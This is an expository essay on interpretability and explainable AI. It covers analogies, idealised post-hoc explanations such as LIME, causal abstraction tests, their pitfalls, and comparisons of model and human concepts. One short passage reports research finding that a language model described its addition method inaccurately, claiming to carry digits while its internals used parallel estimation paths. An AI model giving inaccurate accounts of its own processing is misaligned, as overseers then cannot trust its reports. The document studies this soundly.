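- Positive: the weights stay fixed while the network runs, like the program's code, and determine what happens to each input. Researchers can stop either computation, change a stored number and let it continue. In neither case does a complete copy of the code reveal what its parts are for.
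- Negative: nobody wrote the network's weights, so there is no original source code to recover and no programmer's plan behind it. Changing one instruction can crash a program, while a slight change to one weight usually makes little difference to a network.
- Neutral: it is unknown how far a network's activations divide into meaningful pieces, as a program's memory divides into variables, and whether large networks contain anything like subroutines.

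Olah's conclusion that researchers must break activations into meaningful pieces depends on the neutral part of the analogy. The analogy is a good reason to look for such pieces, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

Unlike researchers who know both programs and networks, a newcomer can't keep the three parts separate. People tend to carry over whole systems of relations from the familiar case, a process psychologists call structure mapping. Someone told that a network is like a program may conclude that engineers can find the faulty line of code and correct it. To prevent this, whoever offers the analogy must also mention the relevant differences.

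### Must understanding rest on truths?

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to the amount of gas n and its temperature T, with R a constant. It explains why halving the volume doubles the pressure: the molecules hit the walls twice as often. The explanation assumes that molecules take up no room and exert no forces on each other, which isn't true of any real molecules.

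How much this matters depends on the conditions and the question. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 50 °C in 26.5 litres, the ideal gas law gives a pressure of 1.00 atmosphere, while van der Waals's equation, which allows for the size and attraction of the molecules, gives 0.997. In 0.265 litres at the same temperature, the ideal gas law gives 100 atmospheres and van der Waals's equation about 68. If the question is why carbon dioxide turns to liquid when you cool and compress it, the ideal gas law can't explain it, because it ignores the attraction that holds the liquid together.

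Philosophers disagree about whether people can understand something through a falsehood. Catherine Elgin thinks they can, and calls idealisations "felicitous falsehoods". Angela Potochnik argues that scientists need idealisations because the world contains too many causal patterns to take in at once. Scientists can make one pattern visible by deliberately misdescribing some of the others. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes the opposing view of *factivists*, who hold that genuine understanding requires true explanations and that simplifications are merely useful tools. Jonathan Kvanvig defends a milder version, in which peripheral errors are harmless but the central claims must be true. Elgin's counterexample is Copernicus, who understood the planets better than Ptolemy did, although his central claim that the Earth goes round the sun in a circle is false.

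A factivist can reply that the central claim about the gas is true. On this view, physicists who say that the molecules don't interact mean that the interactions hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas. Elgin would say that the false description itself provides the understanding. This disagreement matters little for explanations of AI models, because both sides can agree that a student may infer from the law what happens when a thin gas is compressed, but not that molecules have no size.

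### A second model that imitates the first

Many explanations of AI models are simplifications of this kind. *Post-hoc* methods leave the original model unchanged and often build a second, simpler model to imitate it. A popular method called LIME explains how a model classified one photograph. It makes many copies of the photograph with different patches greyed out and records the original model's response to each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to these responses, counting a copy more heavily the closer it is to the original photograph, and shows the user the patches with the largest weights. For the original woodpecker classifier, greying out the crown lowers the total far more than greying out the trunk, so LIME might show the crown and grey out everything else.

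Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that such explanations "must be wrong". If a second model built to explain the original matched it perfectly, it could replace the original. If it matches only 90 per cent of the time, 10 per cent of the explanations are wrong, and users can't trust any of them.

Rudin adds that even a second model whose outputs nearly match the original's may rely on different inputs. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could imitate the original fairly accurately with the rule that black people will be arrested. Telling a defendant "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black" would then misstate what the original model computes. Rudin wants people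 to call the results of such methods "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The philosopher Will Fleisher calls this type of criticism the *rationalisation objection*, because the second model resembles somebody who makes a decision and then invents a good reason for it.

Rudin's first argument applies only to explanations that are themselves predictive models. The explanation "red counts heavily towards woodpecker" is true of the original classifier, but it couldn't replace the classifier because nobody could compute a prediction from it. Her argument about race is harder to answer, because the explanatory model gives the wrong reason even when its prediction is right.

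Fleisher accepts that the second model works differently from the original and sometimes disagrees with it. He denies that people can therefore learn little from it, since the ideal gas law has both faults too. His reply is that post-hoc methods can produce idealised scientific models of AI models. He lists three benefits that good idealisations have, and argues that LIME can have all of them:

- They make the subject simple enough to grasp. A weighted sum is far easier to follow than a deep network.
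- They mark what makes no important difference by setting its influence to an obviously false value, such as zero. Greying out the trunk does this.
- They isolate one pattern from many. LIME considers only photographs similar to the one in question.

Fleisher illustrates the third benefit with vampire bats, which feed neighbours that have failed to find blood. To explain how this could evolve, biologists model repeated exchanges between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Sex and chance affect how real bats evolve, but biologists leave them out to see how sharing becomes advantageous in the long run.

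### What the reply requires

Not every distortion is as harmless as those in the gas law. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The distance that road pollution travels matters a great deal to who is to blame, so the assumption put too much of the blame on farms. It was later removed.

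Sullivan takes from Strevens the rule that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. As the bats show, this is stricter than Potochnik's view, which lets scientists ignore things that affect the outcome if they don't matter to the question being asked. Sullivan considers three ways to turn Strevens's rule into a test. Let *b* be the original model and *e* the explanation model. The *map* rule requires both to give the same output for every input *x*:

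*b*(*x*) = *e*(*x*)

The *elimination* rule concerns a particular decision. If *X* is the full set of input features and *Y* is any set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then removing *Y* must leave the decision unchanged:

*b*(*X* − *Y*) = *b*(*X*)

The *prob* rule requires only that map or elimination holds with a probability above some threshold. Sullivan thinks this may be enough for finding faults or bias in a model, but not for users who want the actual reason for a decision.

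The explanation "only the red crown mattered" passes the elimination test for the usual photograph, because the total without the bark is still 3. It would fail for a photograph with a red activation of 1.2 and a bark activation of 3. The total there is 2.1, so the answer is "woodpecker", but without the bark it would be 1.8 and the answer would change. The elimination test also rejects the explanation in Rudin's race example, since removing age and criminal history would change many of the predictions. The map rule would not reject it if the two models always agreed.

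Sullivan thinks that LIME and SHAP, a related method that divides the credit for a decision among the inputs, often fail as idealisations. In a comparison she cites, even the best method of this kind only approached 85 per cent agreement with the original model. Other researchers produced LIME and SHAP explanations that hid the most important feature. Fleisher concedes that existing methods often disagree with each other. His reply shows that a post-hoc explanation can provide understanding, but it gives no reason to trust a particular untested explanation.

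The reply also holds only if people know where the simplification fails. Sullivan notes that users of the ideal gas law generally know enough physics to recognise its false assumptions, whereas people who receive explanations of AI decisions often know little about machine learning. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) describes a dilemma. If experts give a layperson a sketch without saying how it departs from the full story, the sketch can mislead. If they list every departure, they may overwhelm the person with the detail the sketch was meant to avoid. Räz suggests having an expert explain the departures that matter for that person's purpose, but notes that this takes far more resources than giving everyone the same sketch.

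Rudin would avoid the problem by using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. She reports that three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 factors. Räz agrees that people should prefer the simple model when accuracy is equal. When it isn't, the simple model is easier to describe truthfully but gives a less accurate picture of the world. Oh gives another reason to accept approximations, arguing that complete and entirely true explanations may be unattainable for complex AI systems. But Oh wants approximations to be rigorously tested and their limits acknowledged.

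### Explaining decisions by beliefs and desires

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that treat a model as though it had reasons. He builds on Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone who assumes that a chess computer wants to win and knows the rules can often guess its next move without looking at its code. Zerilli applies the word "belief" to whatever has the same role in interpreting a machine's behaviour as a belief has in interpreting a person's. He calls this an "analogical use" of the word, and doesn't think that machines literally have beliefs.

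Zerilli observes that when a council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, so that they can judge whether the ban was justified. They don't ask for scans of the councillors' brains. He argues that the same kind of explanation will usually do when a machine takes over a decision from a person, but it has to be brief and let people predict the machine's behaviour reliably.

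Zerilli discusses a case in which LIME revealed that a network distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Put in terms of belief, the explanation is "I believe that snow indicates a wolf, and this picture has snow", which anybody can see is a bad reason. Zerilli also mentions a tool that used 137 variables to predict reoffending, although other researchers could reproduce its predictions from age and number of previous convictions alone.

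By his standard of accuracy, an explanation of a machine should predict its behaviour at least as well as people's stated reasons predict their own behaviour. He admits that it may be impossible to measure how well people's reasons do this, so his standard is hard to apply. He also assumes that the machine has no hidden motives, which is reasonable for the classifiers he discusses but would need separate support for other systems.

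The race example shows a weakness in judging an explanation by how well it predicts. Zerilli accepts that citing race would be somewhat misleading if the model didn't use it, but thinks the explanation would still be valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. But a defendant who read it would reasonably infer that someone of another race with the same age and record would get a lower score, which would be false.

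Zerilli agrees that deeper explanations are sometimes necessary, for example to repair a malfunction or make sense of a surprising correlation. He cites a system that linked asthma with recovery from pneumonia. The link probably arose because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, not because asthma protected them. A correct report of the system's "belief" can therefore still mislead people about medicine.

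### From the model to the world

Explaining how a model works is different from using it to explain something in the world. In the earlier paper *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the second can succeed even if the model is opaque. The main obstacle is *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70 per cent of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, although any coin would stay in an evenly mixed neighbourhood. The model shows how segregation could arise from individual preferences, but researchers need evidence about why people moved to show that it arose this way in a real city.

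Sullivan then compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs attention, at least on the mostly white skin it was trained on. The other predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures of each person, it scored 91 per cent for men and 83 per cent for women at telling a gay person from a straight one. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both faces and orientation. But the network also picked up grooming and the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with those hormones. It predicts well but does not help people understand what causes sexual orientation.

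Some philosophers reply that evidence for the link gives only a weak form of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a network also requires understanding the network. Jensen (2026) notes in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that the debate continues. Either way, a faithful explanation of a network isn't necessarily a true explanation of the world. For example, "It relies on snow" correctly explains how the network recognises wolves, but not what makes an animal a wolf.

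Sullivan's demand for evidence applies equally to explanations of neural networks. Someone who compares a classifier to a birdwatcher needs evidence from the classifier, just as Schelling needed evidence from cities.

### A criterion for accuracy

*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, warns against both faithful explanations that nobody can use and friendly stories with little connection to what the model did. A usable criterion for accuracy must rule out such stories without rejecting every idealisation. An analogy or simplification is accurate for a stated question if the conclusions it supports about the model are true. Those conclusions are the ones its intended audience would reasonably draw in answering the question, after hearing any stated limits.

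Suppose we ask which bird the original classifier is more likely to call a woodpecker, one with a red crown against the sky or a brown one on a tree trunk. A birdwatcher would choose the bird with the red crown. The classifier also favours that bird, with totals of 3 and 0.3 if the activations are the same as before. The birdwatcher analogy is accurate for this question, but not for the altered classifier, which gives totals of 0.2 and 4.5.

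Now suppose mud covers the red crown of a woodpecker on a trunk. A birdwatcher would look at the bill instead and might still recognise the bird. The original classifier has no activation for bills, so its total falls to 0.3 and it no longer outputs "woodpecker". The analogy is inaccurate in this case unless the explainer adds that the birdwatcher knows only two field marks and pays little attention to one of them.

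An analogy that supports hardly any inferences meets the criterion too easily. From "It works like a brain", a reader can't infer a definite answer about either the brown bird or the muddy one. To be useful as well as accurate, an analogy has to support enough inferences to answer the question.

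## How can one test whether an explanation is true of a network?

Checking that an explanation predicts a network's outputs isn't enough to show that it is true, because different processes can give the same outputs, as with the decimal and binary cash registers. Suppose a network receives three single-digit numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and outputs their sum. It might add *a* and *b* first, or *b* and *c*, or *a* and *c*, or all three in one step. It might also have memorised all 1,000 answers. All of these processes give the correct sum for every input.

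*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) treats such possibilities as competing hypotheses about GPT-2 small, a language model trained to add three numbers. It compares them at each layer, because an early layer may still hold three separate numbers while a later layer may hold a partial or complete sum.

Researchers have to look inside the network to choose between the hypotheses. A common tool is a *probe*, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. If a probe can recover *a* + *b*, the activations contain that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that tests whether the network uses that information.

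### Swapping activations between inputs

The researchers first restate the explanation as a *causal model*, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. If the explanation is that the network adds *a* and *b* first, the causal model has an intermediate variable *S* = *a* + *b* and an output *S* + *c*. The researchers then choose a *mapping*, which assigns each variable to a part of the network that might hold its value. Finally, they test the mapping with *interchange interventions*.

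An interchange intervention needs two inputs, a base and a source. Here the base is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source is (4, 5, 6). The researchers run the network on the source and record the activations in the part that supposedly holds *S*. Then they run it on the base again, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the calculation continue. If the explanation is right, *S* changes from 3 to 9 while *c* is still 3, so the output changes from 6 to 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use these activations, and an output of 15 would suggest that they also carry *c*.

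In general, if the source is (*a*′, *b*′, *c*′), the explanation predicts

output after the swap = (*a*′ + *b*′) + *c*

If this is true for every base and source, and the corresponding test succeeds for the part that holds *c*, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. Interventions on the explanation and on the network then always have matching effects.

One successful swap is weak evidence for a hypothesis, because other hypotheses may predict the same output. If the chosen part held *b* + *c*, the swap would change its value from 5 to 11, and adding the base's *a* would again give 12. The output would also be 12 if the part held *a* + *c*, because each number in the source is 3 larger than its counterpart in the base. A source of (7, 5, 0) separates the three hypotheses, since the output would be 15 if the part held *a* + *b*, 6 if it held *b* + *c*, and 9 if it held *a*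 + *c*.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps that come out as predicted. Here are five invented swaps for the hypothesis that the network adds *a* and *b* first:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Actual output | As predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | Yes |
| (1, 2, 3) | (7, 5, 0) | 15 | 15 | Yes |
| (5, 0, 4) | (1, 1, 7) | 6 | 6 | Yes |
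| (2, 2, 5) | (3, 1, 8) | 9 | 9 | Yes |
| (0, 3, 2) | (9, 9, 1) | 20 | 19 | No |

Four of the five swaps succeed, so the accuracy is 80 per cent. But the fourth success means little, because *S* is 4 for both inputs and the output would have been 9 anyway. Geiger and colleagues call a swap *impactful* if it should change the output. If we count only impactful swaps, the accuracy is three out of four, or 75 per cent. The failure might be a fluke, or the explanation might be true for small sums and false for large ones.

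The same experiment distinguishes the original woodpecker classifier from the altered one that relies on bark. The base is a brown bird against the sky, and the source is the usual woodpecker photograph. Moving only the red activation changes the original classifier's answer to "woodpecker", but not the altered classifier's.

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not", and a tree of logical rules determined the correct answers. BERT answered 88 per cent of new examples correctly, compared with 46 per cent for an older type of network. To test whether BERT computed the tree's intermediate steps, the researchers swapped activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 examples, a million swaps for each location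 tested. They looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. For almost every step, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the older network. The explanation was therefore true of BERT on some inputs but not all.

For one intermediate step, the relation between two noun phrases, probes found the information at nearly every location examined, but swaps showed that it affected the answer at only a few.

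### Finding the variables

The example assumed that some group of units holds *S* and nothing else, which is rarely true of trained networks. Suppose one unit's activation is *S* + 2*c* and another's is *S* − 2*c*. Neither activation equals *S*, but their average does. Researchers can replace the average with its value for the source, keep the difference between the activations the same, and calculate the two new activations. This amounts to rotating the axes along which they measure the activations before swapping values.

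*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that was given two pairs of objects and had to judge whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matched the relation within the second. Psychologists had suggested the obvious procedure of comparing the objects in each pair and then comparing the two results. Researchers couldn't find this procedure in the network when they treated groups of units as the variables, but they could after rotating the activations of a layer. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns the rotation by adjusting it until as many swaps as possible have the predicted result.

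Geiger and colleagues conclude that whether a network carries out an algorithm depends on which mappings are allowed. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where the network represents each variable. To locate the variables, researchers need the stricter requirement that each one has its own separate part of the network, possibly after a rotation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes many other interpretability methods in the same framework and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

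### Mappings that do the work themselves

If researchers search for a mapping and allow it to be any calculation, the mapping itself could produce the result they are testing for. As long as the activations retain enough information about the photograph, the mapping could detect red crowns and then adjust the activations to produce whatever answer the explanation predicts. Researchers would then find a "red crown" variable even in a classifier that relies on bark.

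Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. They show that, without limits on the mapping, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, in the sense that swaps between inputs can test. The proof rests on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
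- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
- At every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption gives the mapping access to all the information about the input, and the third ensures that it can always obtain the output it needs. The paper argues that both hold approximately in practice, with some exceptions.

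Their experiments show that a computer can learn such mappings, even for networks that violate the fifth assumption. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect for models with random weights. These models had learned nothing, so the success must have come from the mapping. When the mapping could only rotate the activations, accuracy was close to perfect only for the fully trained model, and it rose during training roughly as the model learned the task.

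Most researchers therefore allow only rotations or other linear mappings. This assumes that networks store information linearly, but some don't. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's position in the size of a pattern of activation and its identity in the pattern's direction. Researchers may miss such variables if they allow only linear mappings, but if they allow every mapping, they will find whatever they look for. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*, and they know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

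Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued decades ago that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, claims that a system carries out a computation become trivial. Causal abstraction was supposed to be a stricter test because it also requires interventions to have the right effects, but the theorem shows that it is still not strict enough.

A better defence is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible mapping with one set of names and tested it with a completely different set, and its accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem. So an explanation deserves more confidence if its mapping still works when the names, the kinds of photograph or the range of numbers change.

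### A false feature with a simple mapping

Even a linear mapping can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They then add a unit that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect what the model writes. The explanation that feminine subjects lead to plural verbs would be false of this model.

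An example with invented numbers shows how this explanation can pass the swap test. Suppose the unused gender activation is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the activation that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. The model writes "are" if the verb activation is positive. The two activations add up to −4 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". A mapping that treats this sum as the variable replaces the sum for "the man" with 2 and keeps the difference between the activations the same. This changes the verb activation from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are". The mapping has changed the verb with gender information that the model never uses.

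Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It combines one direction in the activations that distinguishes the inputs with another that changes the output, although the two are unrelated when the model runs normally. Here the ordinary outputs reveal the mistake, because the model writes "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". A false explanation is more dangerous when it also predicts the ordinary outputs correctly. The researchers report parasite features in real models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using mappings only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that a faithful explanation must pass the swap test, but that passing doesn't prove an explanation is faithful.

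Without a swap, changing "man" to "woman" in the sentence leaves the verb activation at −1, which is good evidence that gender doesn't control the verb.

### Several explanations can pass

Researchers who avoid all these mistakes may still find more than one explanation that passes. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

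The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed. They found 85 in a network with only two hidden layers of three units each. On average, they could interpret each circuit as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

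The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four tasks. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

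The conflict is smaller than the circuit counts suggest, because a network can contain redundant parts, in which case each of two circuits could do the job alone. The perfect mappings for two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because the swaps suggest that the intermediate steps of both control the output. The two algorithms also do not describe the network at different levels of detail, like organs and cells, because Méloux and colleagues kept the question and the kind of explanation the same.

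They suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This is reasonable as long as the explanations do make identical predictions, but two explanations of a network can make the same predictions for every input researchers have tried and different ones for the next input.

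For people who want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues recommend stricter tests that account for the whole network and require a causal reason for ignoring the parts an explanation leaves out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different account only because it has one extra component.

### Which explanation to prefer

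The problem has already come up in research on less artificial examples. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) mention two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. To help researchers choose between such explanations, they collect *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important for this choice.

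Researchers can measure an explanation's simplicity by counting the things it mentions, by its length, or by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Which of two explanations is simpler can depend on the measure.

*Fruitfulness* is the probability that an explanation gives to observations made after it was proposed. It differs from accuracy, which concerns the observations the explanation was designed to fit. The flexible mapping, for example, was accurate but not fruitful, because it failed on new names.

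An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change would improve the balance between its fit and its complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this as a local maximum of

log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is the probability that explanation *E* gives to the data and *k*(*E*) is its complexity. In the table of swaps, somebody could rescue the hypothesis by adding "except that the network loses 1 when *S* is 18". If this exception takes 10 bits to state, it has to make the observed outputs more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable to be worth adding. One failed swap is unlikely to justify that, but a long series of similar failures could.

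Other virtues of an explanation include *co-explanation*, which measures how much better it accounts for observations together than one at a time, and *nomologicity*, the appeal to general laws. An account of how the network does addition would do well on co-explanation if it also explained the network's mistakes.

These virtues partly answer both objections. If researchers count the mapping as part of the explanation, they will heavily penalise a mapping complicated enough to solve the task itself. Fruitfulness can separate explanations that agree on all the old data. But the penalty depends on how researchers measure complexity, and fruitfulness doesn't help if the explanations also agree on the new data. The virtues therefore give good reason to prefer one explanation, but fall well short of proving it true.

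### A network with known units

Researchers could evaluate their methods more easily if they had a network whose correct description they already knew. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a partial substitute. They trained a five-layer language model, with 8,192 units in the main processing block of each layer, on short children's stories. For each piece of text, only the eight most active units in a block may pass anything on. This forces units to specialise and makes the block's output exactly the sum of at most eight known contributions.

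To check whether the units were understandable, the researchers had another language model describe the passages that activated a unit most strongly, then use the description to guess which new passages would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for an ordinary network that modelled the stories equally well and 50 per cent for chance. One unit responded to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story.

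The network also had small circuits. It gave "eat" a probability of 0.98 as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven units alone produced 95 per cent of that probability. One of them was for hunger, and strongly reversing its activation made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. But removing all eleven still left 20 per cent of the original probability, so other units also contributed.

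The network's main use is to test methods that claim to recover a model's real units. The researchers compared a sparse autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct a block's output from that same output, with a *transcoder*, which learns to predict the output from the block's input. They measured how closely the directions each method found matched the known ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The transcoder averaged 0.709 and the sparse autoencoder 0.465. This comparison would have been impossible with an ordinary language model, because nobody knows what the right directions are.

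Korznikov and colleagues can therefore show that one method finds the units better than another. But their network doesn't come with a known algorithm, so they can't use it to determine which of two accounts of how the units work together is correct. It is also a small model designed to be easy to interpret, so a method that works on it may do worse on networks that weren't designed that way.

### Carrying the one

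Explanations can also come from the model itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how one of the company's language models adds two-digit numbers. When they asked the model how it had reached an answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. But when the researchers traced the calculation through the model's internal features, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit.

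For 36 + 59, suppose the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97. The second path uses only the 6 and the 9, whose sum ends in 5. The only number in the range that ends in 5 is 95, so the model can combine the two results without carrying.

Both accounts are easy to understand, and both lead to 95, so the answer alone can't show which is true. The tracing evidence supports only the second. An interchange intervention could test the model's own account directly. If the model carries a one for 36 + 59, some part of it should represent the carry, and copying that part's activations into a run on 31 + 52 should change the answer from 83 to 93.

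## Do networks represent the objects and concepts that people think in?

An interchange intervention can show that a network uses a certain variable, but people may have no word for that variable. The argument for object-centred explanations depends on networks dividing up the world roughly as people do, so that accurate descriptions of the networks mention things like a tree's crown and bark. Researchers have looked for evidence of this in models' judgements about which things are alike and in the models' activations.

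### The odd one out

Psychologists study people's concepts partly by asking which things seem similar. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car (*VICE*, 2022), and decides which two are most alike, leaving the third as the odd one out. The choice depends on all three objects. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if the third is wine, which has more in common with milk than a tomato does (*Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, 2019).

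*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compared two AI models with people on this task. The human data were 4.7 million judgements that 12,340 people had made online about photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. These cover less than half a per cent of the 1.06 billion possible triplets, but they are enough to work out what the choices depend on.

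To do this, a computer gives each object a list of numbers, one for each *dimension*. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their numbers, dimension by dimension. The probability that somebody pairs objects *i* and *j* when the third is *k* is then

P(*i* with *j*) = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) + exp(*s*ᵢₖ) + exp(*s*ⱼₖ)]

The computer starts with random numbers and adjusts them until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Suppose it gives the suit 1 and the car 1.5 on one dimension, the flamingo 2 on another, and zero everywhere else. The suit and the car have a similarity of 1.5, and each has a similarity of zero to the flamingo. The formula predicts that about 69 per cent of people will leave out the flamingo.

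Two constraints make the result easier to interpret. No number can be negative, so dimensions can't cancel each other out. Most numbers must be close to zero, so only a few dimensions describe each object. People name each dimension afterwards by looking at the objects with the highest numbers on it. If those are a suit, a car and a lamp, they might call the dimension "made by people".

Du and colleagues gave the same 4.7 million triplets to ChatGPT-3.5, which read short descriptions of the objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw the photographs. They kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 that earlier research had found in people.

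| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions that are easy to name, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlate strongly with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| New choices predicted correctly (chance is 33.3%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest accuracy possible, given inconsistent answers | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |

Both models had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Du and colleagues applied the procedure to random representations and got dimensions that nobody could interpret, so the procedure alone doesn't produce nameable dimensions. People also had dimensions for red, white and black, which neither model had. The models tended to divide categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, headwear or livestock. If a person groups two objects because both are red, ChatGPT-3.5 may choose a different pair because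 both give protection.

Both models are very old, but later work on language models is consistent with the general picture. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), representations taken from language models also predicted people's odd-one-out choices, but less accurately than would be possible given how often people agree with one another.

### Human-like answers and less human-like activations

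A faithful explanation has to fit what happens inside a model, not just the choices it makes. Du and colleagues couldn't inspect the internals of ChatGPT-3.5 or Gemini, but they could inspect those of two open models. For each open model, they measured the similarity between objects once from its odd-one-out answers and once from its activations. The two measures correlated only moderately, at 0.55 for the language model Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, which also takes images.

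Similarities based on Qwen2-VL's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, but those based on its activations correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, there was hardly any difference between the two. The Qwen2-VL activations came from the part of the model that processes images, so later layers may organise objects in a more human way. Still, someone who saw only the answers would overestimate how closely the image-processing part matches the way people organise objects.

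The choice of task also affects the result. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared similarities based on lists of properties, odd-one-out choices and ratings of pairs. It argues that people's judgements reveal much the same structure whichever task they do, while a language model's structure changes with the task. Similarities calculated from the model's property lists accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in people's ratings of pairs, compared with 69 per cent for those calculated from its odd-one-out choices. The models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the warning about relying on one task still applies.

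### An "animal" dimension that includes cages

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, avoided relying on a model's answers by using only its activations. They studied VGG-16, an image classifier that can't answer questions. For each set of three photographs, they compared the activations in the layer just before the output and treated the pair with the most similar activations as the network's choice. They did this for 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 photographs of the same 1,854 objects, then fitted dimensions to the choices in broadly the same way as for people.

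They found 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people. Twelve volunteers suggested names for each of the network's dimensions after looking at the photographs that scored highest on it. Many of the names seemed familiar, such as "food-related", "round" and "green". But most human dimensions concerned what things are or what they are for, whereas far more of the network's dimensions concerned how things look, or combined both kinds of information.

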